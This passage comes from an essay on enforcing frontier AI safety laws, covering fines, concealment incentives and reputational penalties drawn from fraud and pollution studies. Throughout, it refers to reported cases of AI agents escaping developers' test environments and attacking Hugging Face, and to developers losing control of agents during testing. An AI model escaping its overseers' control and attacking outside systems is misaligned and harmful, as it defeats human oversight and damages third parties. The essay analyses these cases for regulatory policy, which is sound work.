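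The Midas Project, a watchdog, could make its case within days of the release because OpenAI had published both its promise and an account of what it had done. Proving a violation would be harder. A court would have to interpret a rule that OpenAI wrote for itself, then decide whether the model had an ability that, according to OpenAI, nobody can yet measure definitively. OpenAI relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgment. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, which suggests that the new model had the ability but probably wouldn't settle the question in court.

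Bonta's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. By December 2026 it had announced no action over the release. Only the attorney general can sue for SB 53's fines, so if his office drops a case or never opens one, nobody else can collect them.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

By December 2026, no authority had announced a fine on a frontier developer under a frontier safety law. That isn't yet strong evidence of weak enforcement, because California's law had been in force for less than a year and the European Commission had been able to impose fines for only about four months.

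California has become more active. Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) reported in February that Bonta was building an AI accountability programme. His November suit against OpenAI is the most serious case so far, but the complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance statutes, not SB 53. One likely reason is that the Hugging Face attack fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to a Politico report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

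The suit also shows how much an investigator depends on the company it is investigating. The California Department of Justice says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of every incident it knew about. The department also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. If the state's account is right, the case has stalled partly at the investigation step, even though the attack was public.

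The European Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office also opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for businesses that build on other companies' models. Mills's *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (2026) dates the requests to 1 September and says more than 30 companies received them.

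In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their escaped agents. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

Proving a violation may be difficult here too, because some lawyers think the AI Act doesn't apply to models still in testing. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the rules don't apply during testing but do once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The companies could challenge that interpretation in court.

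The Commission's record under the Digital Services Act, its law for large online platforms, gives a rough idea of how quickly it fines companies. It has supervised platforms since April 2023 and has made 20 preliminary findings of a breach, but it has fined only three companies, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*. Some cases are still open, and the Commission closed one against Meta after the company promised changes. The Commission says it aims to improve the services rather than hand out fines. That may be sensible, but it means a company can often break a rule, wait for the Commission to object, and avoid the fine by fixing the problem.

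The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, as *Scoop* first reported on 15 October (Curi, 2026). The subpoenas cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. The agency reportedly plans to question the companies' top executives.

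Even a successful FTC case might not end in a fine. Under its main statute, the agency generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It usually gets an order to stop, and can seek fines if the company later breaks the order.

### Two data-protection cases

No fine for a frontier AI safety violation has reached the last two steps, so the best available evidence on them comes from data protection law.

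In December 2024 Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI. It found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis and had failed to notify it of a March 2023 data breach. OpenAI appealed, and a court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later. Three years after the breach, OpenAI owed nothing unless a higher court revived the penalty, so its expected payment was almost zero even though the Garante had completed four of the six steps.

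European regulators failed to collect their fines from Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company that built its database by copying billions of photographs from sites such as Facebook. Authorities in Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022. France added €5.2 million in 2023 because the company had not complied, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024, bringing the total to €95.7 million.

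Clearview has no office in the EU and disputes that EU law applies to it. The privacy group noyb said in October 2025 that European authorities had found no way to enforce their decisions against the company, and none has announced receiving payment. A British fine of £7.5 million has been before the tribunals since Clearview challenged the regulator's jurisdiction.

*Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) records that Clearview settled privacy claims for $50 million in the United States, its home country. But the claimants accepted a stake in the company's future value instead of cash.

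Fines are easier to collect from frontier developers. OpenAI and Anthropic have European offices and many European customers, and ignoring a final judgment would put that business at risk. For them, the appeal is probably a bigger obstacle than collection, and the earlier steps are bigger obstacles still.

### Whether heavier fines encourage concealment

If reporting an incident can lead to a large fine, a developer has a reason not to report it. The legal scholar Jennifer Arlen made a general version of this argument in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994). Monitoring staff deters some wrongdoing, but it also uncovers evidence that the state can use against the company. Under some rules, a heavier penalty can therefore lead a company to monitor less.

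The state can punish concealment separately from the violation itself. SB 53 penalizes developers that fail to report critical safety incidents, and the European Commission can fine a provider that gives it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. Such penalties can be substantial. Uber paid American states $148 million in 2018 after hiding a data breach for about a year.

The reply works only if the penalty for concealment is large enough. Suppose an incident reveals a violation that carries a fine F, and a developer that reports it is certain to pay. A developer that hides it has a chance p of being found out, and then pays F plus a concealment fine C. Hiding is cheaper on average when

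p × (F + C) < F

If a developer that hides a violation has a 20% chance of being caught, reporting is cheaper only if the fine for concealment is more than four times the fine for the violation. If both fines are $1 million, the maximum in California, reporting costs $1 million and hiding costs $400,000 on average. In New York and Illinois, a court could treat the concealment as a later violation and fine the developer $3 million for it. Hiding would then cost $800,000 on average, still less than reporting. With those fines, the two options would cost the same if the chance of being caught were 25%.

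So the objection is correct if a legislature raises the fine for the underlying violation (F) but not the fine for concealment (C). If F rose to $10 million while C stayed at $1 million, hiding would save the developer $7.8 million on average. Raising C too, or giving a discount to companies that report themselves, would fix this. But if the incident doesn't reveal any violation, F is zero, and even a small concealment fine makes reporting cheaper than hiding.

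A fine for concealing incidents does not penalize a developer that avoids finding out about them. According to The Next Web, OpenAI asked California in August for an amendment requiring developers to monitor models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. This would help because a developer that chose not to look would be breaking the law, and an investigator could prove it without first finding an incident.

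## When a violation costs a company its reputation

When a violation is exposed, a company can lose far more from damage to its reputation than from the fine. This reputational loss is R in Becker's condition, p × (F + R) > b, and was zero in the example of the week's head start. Economists have estimated R for many kinds of misconduct, mostly from share prices. Their estimates range from zero to many times the fine, depending largely on who the company harmed.

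### How an event study works

An event study measures how much a company's share price moves, relative to the market, when news about the company breaks. The price reflects what investors expect the company to earn, so a sudden fall after bad news is roughly their estimate of what the news will cost the company.

Researchers estimate how a share would have moved without the news from how closely it usually follows the market. Suppose a share normally moves by the same percentage as the market. If the market falls 1% one day and the share falls 4%, the abnormal fall is 3 percentage points. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, estimated this relationship for each company over the 260 trading days before a regulator's announcement. They then added up the abnormal movements on the day before the announcement, the day itself and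 the day after, which allows for leaks and late reactions by investors.

Part of the abnormal fall is simply the money that the company will have to pay. If it falsified its accounts, another part is a correction, because the price was too high for as long as investors believed the accounts. The remainder is the estimated reputational loss:

reputational loss = abnormal fall in market value − legal penalties − correction of an inflated price

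*The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) applied this formula to American companies that federal authorities pursued between 1978 and 2002 for falsifying their accounts. The 384 companies with enough data together lost $152.5 billion of market value. Fines accounted for $5.0 billion of this, settlements of shareholders' lawsuits for $8.6 billion, and the correction of inflated prices for $37.4 billion. The remaining $101.5 billion, about two-thirds of the total, was reputational loss.

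Karpoff and colleagues collected 585 cases of fraud, of which only 231 ended with the company paying a fine or a civil settlement. Fines were only a small part of what these frauds cost the companies. For each dollar by which a company had inflated its value, it lost that dollar when the fraud was exposed, plus about 36 cents in legal penalties and $2.71 from the damage to its reputation.

### Harm to customers and harm to outsiders

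American cases are hard to measure because the news arrives in pieces. A newspaper reports a rumour, the regulator confirms an investigation, and the fine and the shareholders' lawsuits follow over several years. British cases used to be much easier to measure. Until about 2011, British financial regulators usually kept an investigation secret until they had finished it, then announced the misconduct, the fine and any compensation together. Shareholders hardly ever sued afterwards.

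Armour and colleagues examined 341 of these announcements, from January 2001 to January 2011. They kept only those about listed companies, then dropped cases in which the news had leaked, the compensation amount was unknown, the company had changed hands or other news had broken at the same time. This left 40 cases.

In 26 of the 40 cases, the company had harmed its own customers or investors. The insurer AXA Sun Life, for example, paid a £500,000 fine in 2004 over misleading advertisements. In the other 14, the company had harmed outsiders, as when the Royal Bank of Scotland paid £750,000 in 2002 for failing to comply with money-laundering rules.

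Share prices fell by 2.62% on average when the victims were customers or investors. Fines and compensation came to 0.31% of the companies' value, which leaves a reputational loss of 2.31%. When the victims were outsiders, share prices rose by 0.24%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Fines were larger for harming outsiders (0.19% of company value) than for harming customers or investors (0.13%), so the size of the fines doesn't explain the difference.

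This study is best known for finding that reputational losses averaged nearly nine times the fines. That average covers all 40 cases, including the 14 that involved outsiders. For the 26 cases in which the company harmed customers or investors, the published averages imply a reputational loss of about 18 times the fine, or seven and a half times the fine and compensation together.

Pollution cases resemble the British cases with outside victims. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly's *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (2005) found that companies that broke environmental law lost significant market value, but that the losses were similar in size to the legal penalties. According to a summary of the same title by the asset manager Mirova, the study's sample contained 478 violations between 1980 and 2000. The average fine or damage award was $13.2 million, and the average compliance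 and cleanup bill was $93.6 million.

*Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) repeated the analysis with newer data. Share prices fell less, and the reputational part of the fall was again not significant.

| Who or what the company harmed | Average change in share value | Reputational part of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| American investors, through false accounts | −38% | About 67% |
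| British customers or investors | −2.62% | About 88% |
| British outsiders | +0.24%, not significant | None found |
| The environment | −1.69% when the press first reported an allegation | About 20%, not significant |

### Why the victim matters

The usual explanation for why only some violations damage a company's reputation is that its customers and other counterparties act in their own interest, the mechanism Iacobucci describes. An insurer's customers have reason to distrust it after it misleads other customers, while a polluting factory's customers still get parts as good as before.

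Armour and colleagues tested a rival explanation, that share prices fall because a company loses profits when it has to stop the misconduct. They compared violations that clearly brought in money, such as selling people unsuitable products, with those that didn't, such as failing to protect customers' confidential information. If lost profits were the cause, share prices should have fallen more for the first group, but they didn't.

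In the American fraud cases, reputation made up a larger share of the loss at companies that did research and development or owned many intangible assets, which also fits the explanation by counterparties. Karpoff and colleagues expected this, because buyers have to rely on trust when they can't write everything they want into a contract. Customers of frontier developers have to rely on trust too, since no contract can list everything an AI model should and shouldn't do.

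But self-interest may not be the full explanation. *Do product market threats discipline corporate misconduct?*, by Chen, Su and colleagues, covers 8,427 American companies from 2000 to 2018, of which 1,318 had at least one recorded violation. Consumer, employee and environmental violations were all associated with slower sales growth, and the association was stronger where there was more competition.

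They suggest three reasons for this. Competition makes it easier for customers to leave. A company that mistreats its employees may lose its customers' trust. And some customers will punish a polluter on principle if another supplier is just as good, because they lose little by switching. This last reason weakens Iacobucci's argument that deliberate punishment is too burdensome to matter in commercial markets.

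The result on environmental violations is hard to reconcile with the share-price studies, although both could be right. The violations might have slowed sales growth too little to show up in the share price, or the slowdown might have another cause. For example, a company in trouble may neglect pollution control and also lose sales for reasons unrelated to its violations. Chen and colleagues avoid claiming that the violations caused the slower growth.

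*Hacking corporate reputations* (Akey, Lewellen and colleagues, 2026) also found that customers reacted. It studied companies whose data hackers had stolen and, separately, 2,700 events that damaged a company's reputation on environmental, social or governance matters. Share values fell by 1% to 1.5% in both groups. Survey measures of brand strength were lower after the data breaches, and more customers left after the other events. The fall in share value includes any legal costs that investors expected, so it doesn't measure reputational loss alone.

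Companies could repair some of this damage fairly cheaply. After a breach, they spent more on security and gave an extra $1.85 million a year to charity for four years. If donations can win back customers whom a violation drove away, the prospect of losing them deters less. Companies raised wages only when the stolen data included employees' records, which suggests that they focus on repairing their reputation with the people whose goodwill they need.

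### What share prices can miss

The share-price studies agree that companies suffer a larger reputational loss for harming customers than for harming outsiders, but they are less informative about how small the loss for harming outsiders is. The British sample included only 14 cases of harm to outsiders. Judging by the spread of the results, the study could easily have missed a reputational loss of 1.5% of a company's value.

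For a large company, a reputational loss can be big enough to deter a violation and still be too small for an event study to detect. In the head-start example, a developer gained about $44 million by skipping a test and had a one-in-five chance of exposure. A reputational loss of $222 million upon exposure would deter it without any fine. For a company worth $100 billion, that loss is 0.22% of its value, and ordinary trading can move a share price by more than that in an hour.

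The environmental studies have more cases, but the same caution applies. Reputational damage made up an estimated fifth or so of the loss, which would be 0.2% of a company's value if that value fell by 1%. The researchers could not distinguish the reputational part from zero, but that does not show it was zero.

The method can also overstate the reputational loss, which is whatever remains after subtracting the other costs and so absorbs any mistake in them. Karpoff and colleagues also deliberately include the cost of new internal controls and of the time managers spend on an investigation. These losses are real, but a company could suffer them even if no customer, investor or supplier asked for different terms.

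The choice of cases affects the results too. Armour and colleagues mention that Haslem, Hutton and Smith studied a large sample of corporate lawsuits and found smaller reputational losses than earlier research had. That sample probably contained many minor disputes. A skipped safety test that harmed nobody may be more like a minor dispute than like a fraud that wiped out a third of a company's value.

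In 2012, Karpoff surveyed more than 50 studies of corporate misconduct. Chen and colleagues describe all of them as evidence that reputational penalties exist, but Armour and colleagues cite the survey for the view that most earlier work finds such penalties only when a company wrongs people who deal with it. Armour and colleagues' summary is closer to the evidence, since Karpoff's own work on pollution found no significant reputational penalty.

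### False safety claims and risks to the public

For AI developers, these results suggest that deceiving customers about safety should cost reputation and that imposing risk on the public mostly should not.

Suppose a developer tells hospitals that its agents cannot leave the systems they are working in, even though its own tests show that they can. Once the hospitals find out, they have good reason to demand a lower price, a stronger guarantee or a different supplier. Now suppose the developer skips a test of whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon. The hospitals may disapprove, but the model handles their records as well as it did before. California's SB 53 sets the same $1 million maximum for both violations.

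If a developer worth $100 billion lost 2.31% of its value for deceiving customers, as the British companies did on average, it would lose $2.31 billion. With a one-in-five chance of exposure, the expected loss is $462 million, more than ten times the $44 million gain from the head start, so a fine would hardly be necessary. If the same developer skipped the biological-weapons test and lost no reputation, the fine would have to exceed $222 million to deter it.

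The British percentage may not carry over to companies this large. Armour and colleagues found that larger companies lost a smaller proportion of their value, perhaps because investors already knew more about them. Their estimate implies that a company ten times as large loses roughly 0.9 percentage points less, although this result disappeared in some versions of the analysis. Even a 1% loss would cost the developer in the example $1 billion, still far more than is needed to deter it.

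If the reputational loss were instead nine times the fine, the fine needed in the head-start example would fall from about $222 million to about $22 million. However, this calculation assumes that reputational loss rises in proportion to the fine, and Armour and colleagues found no such link. Customers seem to care about what a company did, regardless of the size of the fine. So if a legislature raises its maximum fine from $1 million to $22 million, the reputational loss may not rise in proportion.

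A company's reputation can also suffer without a fine, because the public may learn of a violation that the state never proves. Exposure is then more likely than a fine. Suppose a skipped test has a 50% chance of becoming public, which would cause a reputational loss of $60 million, and a 20% chance of leading to a fine. The expected reputational loss is $30 million, so the expected fine has to cover only the remaining $14 million or so of the gain from skipping the test. That requires a fine of about $72 million, compared with $222 million if there were no reputational loss.

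The line between customers and outsiders is also less clear for AI than for pollution. Polluting a river reveals little about the quality of a factory's products, but when an agent escapes from a developer's test environment and attacks a stranger, customers learn something about the agents that the developer sells. A hospital that runs similar agents on its own network has reason to worry about itself, even though it wasn't attacked. The victim's identity is therefore only a rough guide to whether a violation will hurt the developer's reputation. A better guide is whether the violation changes what counterparties expect to happen to them.

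By that standard, failures to control a model should damage a developer's reputation more than failures to prevent misuse. If someone uses a model to plan a poisoning, ordinary customers learn almost nothing about how the model will behave for them.

Competition could make either kind of failure more expensive, but only if customers have a better developer to switch to. If every frontier developer has had agents escape, a worried hospital gains little by switching. The hospital can still buy fewer agents or keep them away from patient records, but that would hurt the whole industry without giving any one developer much reason to be more careful than its rivals.

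Staff are in a different position from customers, because a safety researcher who objects to a developer's conduct on principle can resign even if the product works well. Chen and colleagues report some evidence that employees react badly to environmental violations, which seldom harm them personally. Endangering the public could therefore damage a developer's reputation among the few sought-after researchers it depends on, so that it has to raise salaries or lose talent even if its customers stay. No one knows how large this effect would be.

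### Confidential incident reports

SB 53 keeps incident reports out of public records, along with employees' reports and developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models. The California Legislature reasoned that publishing such details could endanger the public or interfere with the response to an incident.

Starting on 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report on the incidents it reviews, using anonymised and aggregated information that doesn't compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. A customer reading it might learn that a developer lost control of a model, but not which developer. Officials may also pass individual incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies.

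Anonymity spreads the reputational loss across the companies that might have been responsible. Suppose one of five large developers has an incident, and customers would demand $100 million in better terms from it if they knew its name. If they don't know which of the five it was, they might demand $20 million from each. The responsible developer then saves $80 million, and the other four lose that amount between them over an incident they didn't cause. But with so few large developers, people in the industry may often be able to guess which one was responsible.

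There is still a good argument for confidentiality, because a developer that expects publicity may not report at all. Suppose an incident involves no violation, but naming the developer would cost it $15 million in reputation. Suppose also that if the developer hides the incident, it has a 20% chance of being exposed, in which case it would lose the $15 million and pay a $1 million fine for concealment. Hiding costs $3.2 million on average and a confidential report costs nothing, so the developer reports. If the state published every report with the developer's name, reporting would cost $15 million and the developer would do better to hide. The fine for concealment would then have to exceed $60 million to make reporting cheaper than hiding.

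The argument is weaker when the incident does reveal a violation, because a lawsuit over it would be public anyway. If the developer expects its report to lead to a lawsuit and a $1 million fine, reporting costs $16 million in total, while hiding the incident costs $3.4 million on average. So confidentiality encourages developers to report honest accidents, but does much less to encourage them to report incidents they could have prevented by obeying the law.

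Other parts of SB 53 do give customers information for judging developers. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and, for each new model, a summary of their risk assessments and of how far outside evaluators took part. They may redact trade secrets and sensitive security information, but generally have to describe what they removed and why. Customers can use these documents to compare developers' promises, but the documents are less useful for finding out which developers have broken them.

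### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which became public independently of SB 53's reporting system, is the closest thing so far to a test of whether a frontier developer's reputation suffers when it harms an outsider. The British evidence suggests that OpenAI should have lost little, because its agents attacked another company's systems. But the loss may have been larger, because customers may have concluded that OpenAI's agents were unsafe for them too, and California's attorney general alleges that the company had misled customers about its safeguards.

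An event study could not settle the matter, because OpenAI had no publicly traded shares when the attack happened. Even with a share price, the effect would have been hard to measure because the news emerged over several months. News of the attack came out in July, California announced an investigation in September, reports of federal subpoenas followed in October, and the state sued in November. Similar drawn-out sequences made older American cases difficult to measure. Private investors value such a company when they fund it, but they do so only occasionally, and their valuations also reflect everything else that has happened since the last round.

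Revenue is a poor proxy for reputation in an industry that grows this quickly. Anthropic's revenue rose by about 45% between the second and third quarters of 2026, based on the figure Bloomberg reported. The attack on Hugging Face happened in the third quarter, so some of the rise could have come from customers leaving OpenAI. It could also have come from new models or growing demand for AI. Anthropic has had agents escape as well, so the rise could equally be evidence that customers don't much mind such incidents.

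OpenAI's own sales would raise the same problem. If they grew by 20% in a quarter when they would otherwise have grown by 30%, the company would have suffered a substantial reputational loss while reporting excellent results. A popular new model released in the weeks after the attack could hide the loss completely. To see the attack's effect, an observer would need to know whether customers who had heard about it renewed fewer contracts, paid lower prices or demanded stronger guarantees than similar customers of other developers.

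Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, have listed shares and would be easier to study, but a reputational loss from AI might be too small to detect in the share prices of such large businesses. A loss of $500 million is 0.025% of the value of a company worth $2 trillion.

Some costs of the attack are easier to see. At the reported cost of more than $500,000 a day, OpenAI's search of its records would cost more than $45 million if it lasted 90 days. Karpoff and colleagues would count this as reputational loss, although it doesn't depend on what customers think of OpenAI.

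That label doesn't matter much for deterrence. If a developer expects that exposure would force it to spend $45 million on a search, it has as much added reason to prevent escapes as if the fine were $45 million larger. In the head-start example, an unavoidable cost of that size would reduce the fine needed from $222 million to about $177 million. The rest would still have to come from a state fine or from the loss of customers who decided that what happened to Hugging Face could happen to them.

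## Whether fines deter companies that lose no reputation

When a company loses no business after its violations become public, only the fine is left to deter it. Pollution is the closest available test of that situation, because the share-price studies found almost no reputational loss when companies broke environmental law. Pollution is also fairly easy to study, because many factories have to measure what they discharge and economists can compare those measurements before and after a fine.

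### One fine on one paper mill

In *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, Shimshack and Ward (2005) followed 217 large American pulp, paper and paperboard mills from 1988 to 1996. Each mill had a permit limiting the solid matter and oxygen-consuming waste it could discharge into the water. The mills reported their discharges to the authorities every month, so the economists could count violations that nobody had punished.

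Most of the mills' 423 violations over the period went unpunished, and the authorities imposed only 24 fines. These ranged from $500 to $600,000 and averaged $48,000, or about $2,700 for each violation committed. On Becker's reasoning, such fines should have persuaded a mill to comply only when compliance was very cheap.

They seem to have done much more than that. In the year after a fine, the probability of a violation fell by about 64% across all the mills in the state. In a state with ten typical mills, that means roughly one violation a year instead of three. In the second year the reduction was about 27%.

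Shimshack and Ward call this an effect of "regulator reputation", meaning the agency's reputation for toughness rather than the company's own reputation. Mill managers don't know how likely the agency is to punish them, so they learn from what happens to nearby mills. Suppose a manager expects a $48,000 fine and puts the chance of paying it at 5%. The expected penalty is $2,400. If the manager sees a nearby mill fined and raises that estimate to 20%, the expected penalty rises to $9,600, although the law hasn't changed. When an agency lets several violations pass, managers lower their estimates.

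The fined mill improved only slightly more than its neighbours, and the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Most of the benefit therefore came from general deterrence. A researcher who only compared the fined mill with its neighbours might have concluded that the fine did nothing, because the neighbours had improved too.

Milder measures had less effect than fines. The authorities also issued 44 formal orders and notices that cost the mills no money, and Shimshack and Ward detected no effect from them. An extra inspection reduced violations slightly, but most of that effect was gone after a year.

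The size of the fine appears to matter less than whether there is one. A fine 1% larger reduced violations by about 0.11%, which implies that doubling a fine would reduce them by only about 7%. But this result depends partly on the economists' use of a logarithmic scale, on which going from no fine to $48,000 is more than fifteen times as big a step as going from $48,000 to $96,000. That scale makes the first dollars look important almost regardless of how the mills responded, so the study isn't good evidence that large fines are pointless.

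The 64% figure is uncertain for other reasons too. Agencies fine mills after violations, and a mill's bad spell might have ended without the fine. That probably doesn't explain the result, because bad spells faded within about four months and the average fine came more than five months after the violation. A general crackdown, in which an agency fines one mill and telephones the others to warn them, is harder to rule out because the data did not include informal warnings. Only eight of the 23 authorities imposed any of these fines, so the figure also rests on a small number of events.

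The mills could have falsified their reports, but employees who did so risked prison, and reported discharges were about the same whether or not an inspector was present. A more important limitation is that Shimshack and Ward found that fines made violations rarer but had no detectable effect on how far mills exceeded their limits.

*The Effectiveness of Environmental Monitoring and Enforcement* (Gray and Shimshack, 2011) reviews studies of pollution enforcement, most of them American, and supports the general finding. It concludes that enforcement substantially reduces later violations, both at the company an agency targets and at other companies. Emissions also fall, which suggests that companies do more than correct their paperwork.

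*Environmental Violations in the Power Sector* (Foroughi, Hamisheh Bahar and Ng, 2024) reports that after the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) flagged power plants for violations, the plants generated less electricity, improved their fuel, burned less coal and installed scrubbers, which remove pollutants from exhaust gases. Generating less electricity means selling less of it, so companies responded to enforcement in ways that reduced their revenue. However, the study covers plants that the EPA flagged, and a plant can be flagged without paying a fine.

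### Whether the mills paid only the fine

Nobody measured how much reputation these mills lost. The share-price studies suggest that polluters lose little reputation, and the plant-level studies suggest that fines make polluters comply. The conclusion that fines work without reputational loss is a reasonable inference from combining these results.

However, event studies can miss small losses. If a mill's owner was worth $1 billion, a reputational loss of $500,000 would not show in its share price, yet it would be ten times the average fine. Shimshack and Ward say that bad publicity and worse relations with the regulator may add to the harm a fine does to a company. These harms could help explain why mills responded so strongly to such small fines. Compliance may also have been very cheap, or managers may have overestimated their chance of being fined.

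Research on repeat offenders gives an idea of how large these other costs can be. The EPA may classify a factory with serious or repeated air-pollution violations as a "high priority violator". The factory then faces more inspections, higher fines and deadlines for repairs until it has resolved every outstanding violation. One Texas refinery became a high priority violator in 2011 after someone wrongly closed a valve, causing a leak. Its fine for another minor release in 2012 was double what it would otherwise have been. It lost the status in 2013, after investing twice in pollution control.

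Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, estimated the effect of this escalation. They modelled how factories decide whether to invest in pollution control, inferred from factories' actual behaviour how strongly they wanted to avoid each penalty, and simulated a system that did not treat repeat offenders more harshly. In the simulation, pollution damage was 164% higher with the same total fines, and keeping damage at its actual level required fines 519% higher.

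Escalating fines work in the model because a factory can return to lenient treatment by fixing the problem, whereas under a flat schedule it faces the same fine for its fifth violation as for its first. The agency also doesn't have to impose heavy fines on factories that would have made the repair anyway. The percentages come from a simulation and are only as reliable as its assumptions, mainly that factories choose whatever costs them least.

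An earlier version of the paper covers more than 100,000 factories and other facilities from 2007 to 2013. In it, Blundell and colleagues report that high priority violators paid an average of about $8,050 a quarter in fines, while other violators paid about $610, partly because their violations were less serious. But the high priority status itself hurt a factory as much as a further fine of $10,900 a quarter. They suggest that the status may damage the factory's reputation and its relations with the surrounding community. Journalists also obtained and published the EPA's list of factories that were slow to resolve their violations, which drew attention from local politicians and environmental groups.

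More than half of the roughly $19,000 a quarter therefore came from something other than fines. An investment in pollution control cost the average factory as much as a $480,000 fine. Ignoring interest and other savings, a factory that avoided both the fines and the status would recoup that investment in a little over six years, compared with about fifteen if it avoided only the fines. The pollution evidence shows that financial penalties can deter, but some of the effect probably comes from consequences that a fine alone wouldn't have.

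### Polluters that came out ahead

Other evidence suggests that the EPA's fines are often too small. *Profiting from Pollution* (Atkinson, 2023) examined 845 civil court cases that the federal government brought under the Clean Air Act against power plants, refineries and other fixed sources of pollution. In 36% of them, the company's estimated gain from breaking the law exceeded its penalty.

Most of the gain comes from delay. In one of Atkinson's examples, a company should have installed a pollution filter in 2000, for about $708,000, but installed it in 2010, for $1 million. By waiting, the company needed to set aside only about $426,000 in 2000, which would have grown to $1 million by 2010. It was therefore $282,000 better off in 2000, and that sum would have grown to about $662,000 by the time it complied. A fine below $662,000 would leave the company with a profit from the violation.

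Atkinson took this method from the EPA, whose policy is that a penalty should at least remove any significant gain from breaking the law. On average, penalties removed the gain when it was below about $706,000. Above that, they fell short, and the shortfall grew with the size of the violation.

| Court cases, by cost of compliance | Median gain as a multiple of the penalty |
|---|---|
| Most expensive quarter (above $10 million) | 6.3 |
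| Most expensive tenth (above $67 million) | 7.9 |
| Most expensive twentieth | 16.7 |

In total, the companies gained an estimated $4.15 billion and paid $961 million in penalties, which would have had to be 4.3 times as large to cancel the gain.

One of the cases concerned a copper smelter in Arizona owned by the mining company ASARCO. In a 2015 settlement, ASARCO agreed to spend an estimated $150 million to bring the smelter into compliance. It also paid a $4.5 million fine and agreed to spend $9 million on local projects, including paving a road. Atkinson estimates that delaying compliance was worth $32.6 million to the company, which is $19.1 million more than the fine and the local projects combined. He counted only the delay after 2011, although the smelter had been breaking the rules since 2005, so the true gain was probably larger.

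The law would have allowed a fine of about $139 million. The EPA could have sought a larger fine in every case where Atkinson found that the company profited. He thinks the agency settled for less mainly because it had limited resources and wanted the pollution to stop. Companies are more likely to fight a large fine in court, and may keep polluting while they do. On his figures, settling a case in which the company profited prevented between $67 million and $346 million of harm a year on average. An official might sensibly accept a small fine to get that result sooner, even though the next company would learn that it can profit from delay.

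An AI law's maximum fine can be a poor guide to what a developer will pay, because an attorney general who badly wants a dangerous model taken off the market may give up most of the fine in exchange for a quick agreement.

Atkinson's 36% covers only companies that broke the law and ended up in court, so it doesn't measure what share of all opportunities to pollute are profitable. His data leave out companies that installed their filters on time because they feared a penalty. On the other hand, every company in the sample had been caught. A company deciding whether to comply would also have considered the chance of never being caught, which makes violations look more attractive than they do in his figures.

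Larger fines might not fully deter misconduct. *Profitable Misconduct, Corporate Governance, and Law Enforcement* (Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer, 2025) presents a theoretical model in which, when misconduct remains profitable, shareholders can respond to a higher fine by changing how they pay managers. The new contract can restore some or all of the managers' incentive to break the law.

### Cheap repairs and expensive ones

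The evidence from the paper mills and the Clean Air Act cases conflicts, most likely because the gains from violations differed in size. Shimshack and Ward say that violations at the mills depended on things such as maintenance, production levels and how attentive people were. A mill could often avoid a violation by servicing its equipment or running more slowly for a while. The violations that Atkinson found most profitable involved building work costing tens or hundreds of millions of dollars.

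Atkinson's results fit this explanation. In the 64% of cases where the company did not profit, the gain from delaying compliance was usually small. Across his sample, delay was worth about 15% of the cost of compliance, so the $706,000 threshold corresponds to repairs costing roughly $4.7 million. He could not include the EPA's administrative cases, which are simpler and more routine and make up most of the agency's fines. Including them would probably have raised the share of unprofitable violations.

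But none of these studies compared how the same companies responded to fines for cheap and expensive violations, which would be a direct test. They also measured different things. Shimshack and Ward observed what mills did after a fine, while Atkinson calculated whether violations had been profitable but did not examine whether companies broke the law for that reason.

A company's size could affect how it responds to fines, separately from what it gains from a violation. In *When and Why Do Plants Comply?*, Gray and Shadbegian (2005) found that paper mills with larger owners in the 1980s responded less to inspections but more to other enforcement actions. This is mildly encouraging for AI regulation because it suggests that large companies respond to enforcement beyond inspections. It doesn't show that they respond to fines as small as those in American AI laws.

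How much deterrence depends on the fine also varies with whether an authority can stop the gain from a violation. In the 2011 fiscal year, the EPA's enforcement led to $168 million in fines but about $19 billion in required spending on pollution control, according to The Regulatory Review's *Environmental Enforcement*. A polluter profits for as long as it delays that spending, so an order to install the equipment ends the gain even if the fine is trivial. A developer that skips a safety test to release a model a week early has its whole head start before anyone finds out. An order to run the test afterwards would make the model safer but wouldn't take back the customers, so deterrence depends more on the fine than it does in a pollution case.

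### Workplaces and nursing homes

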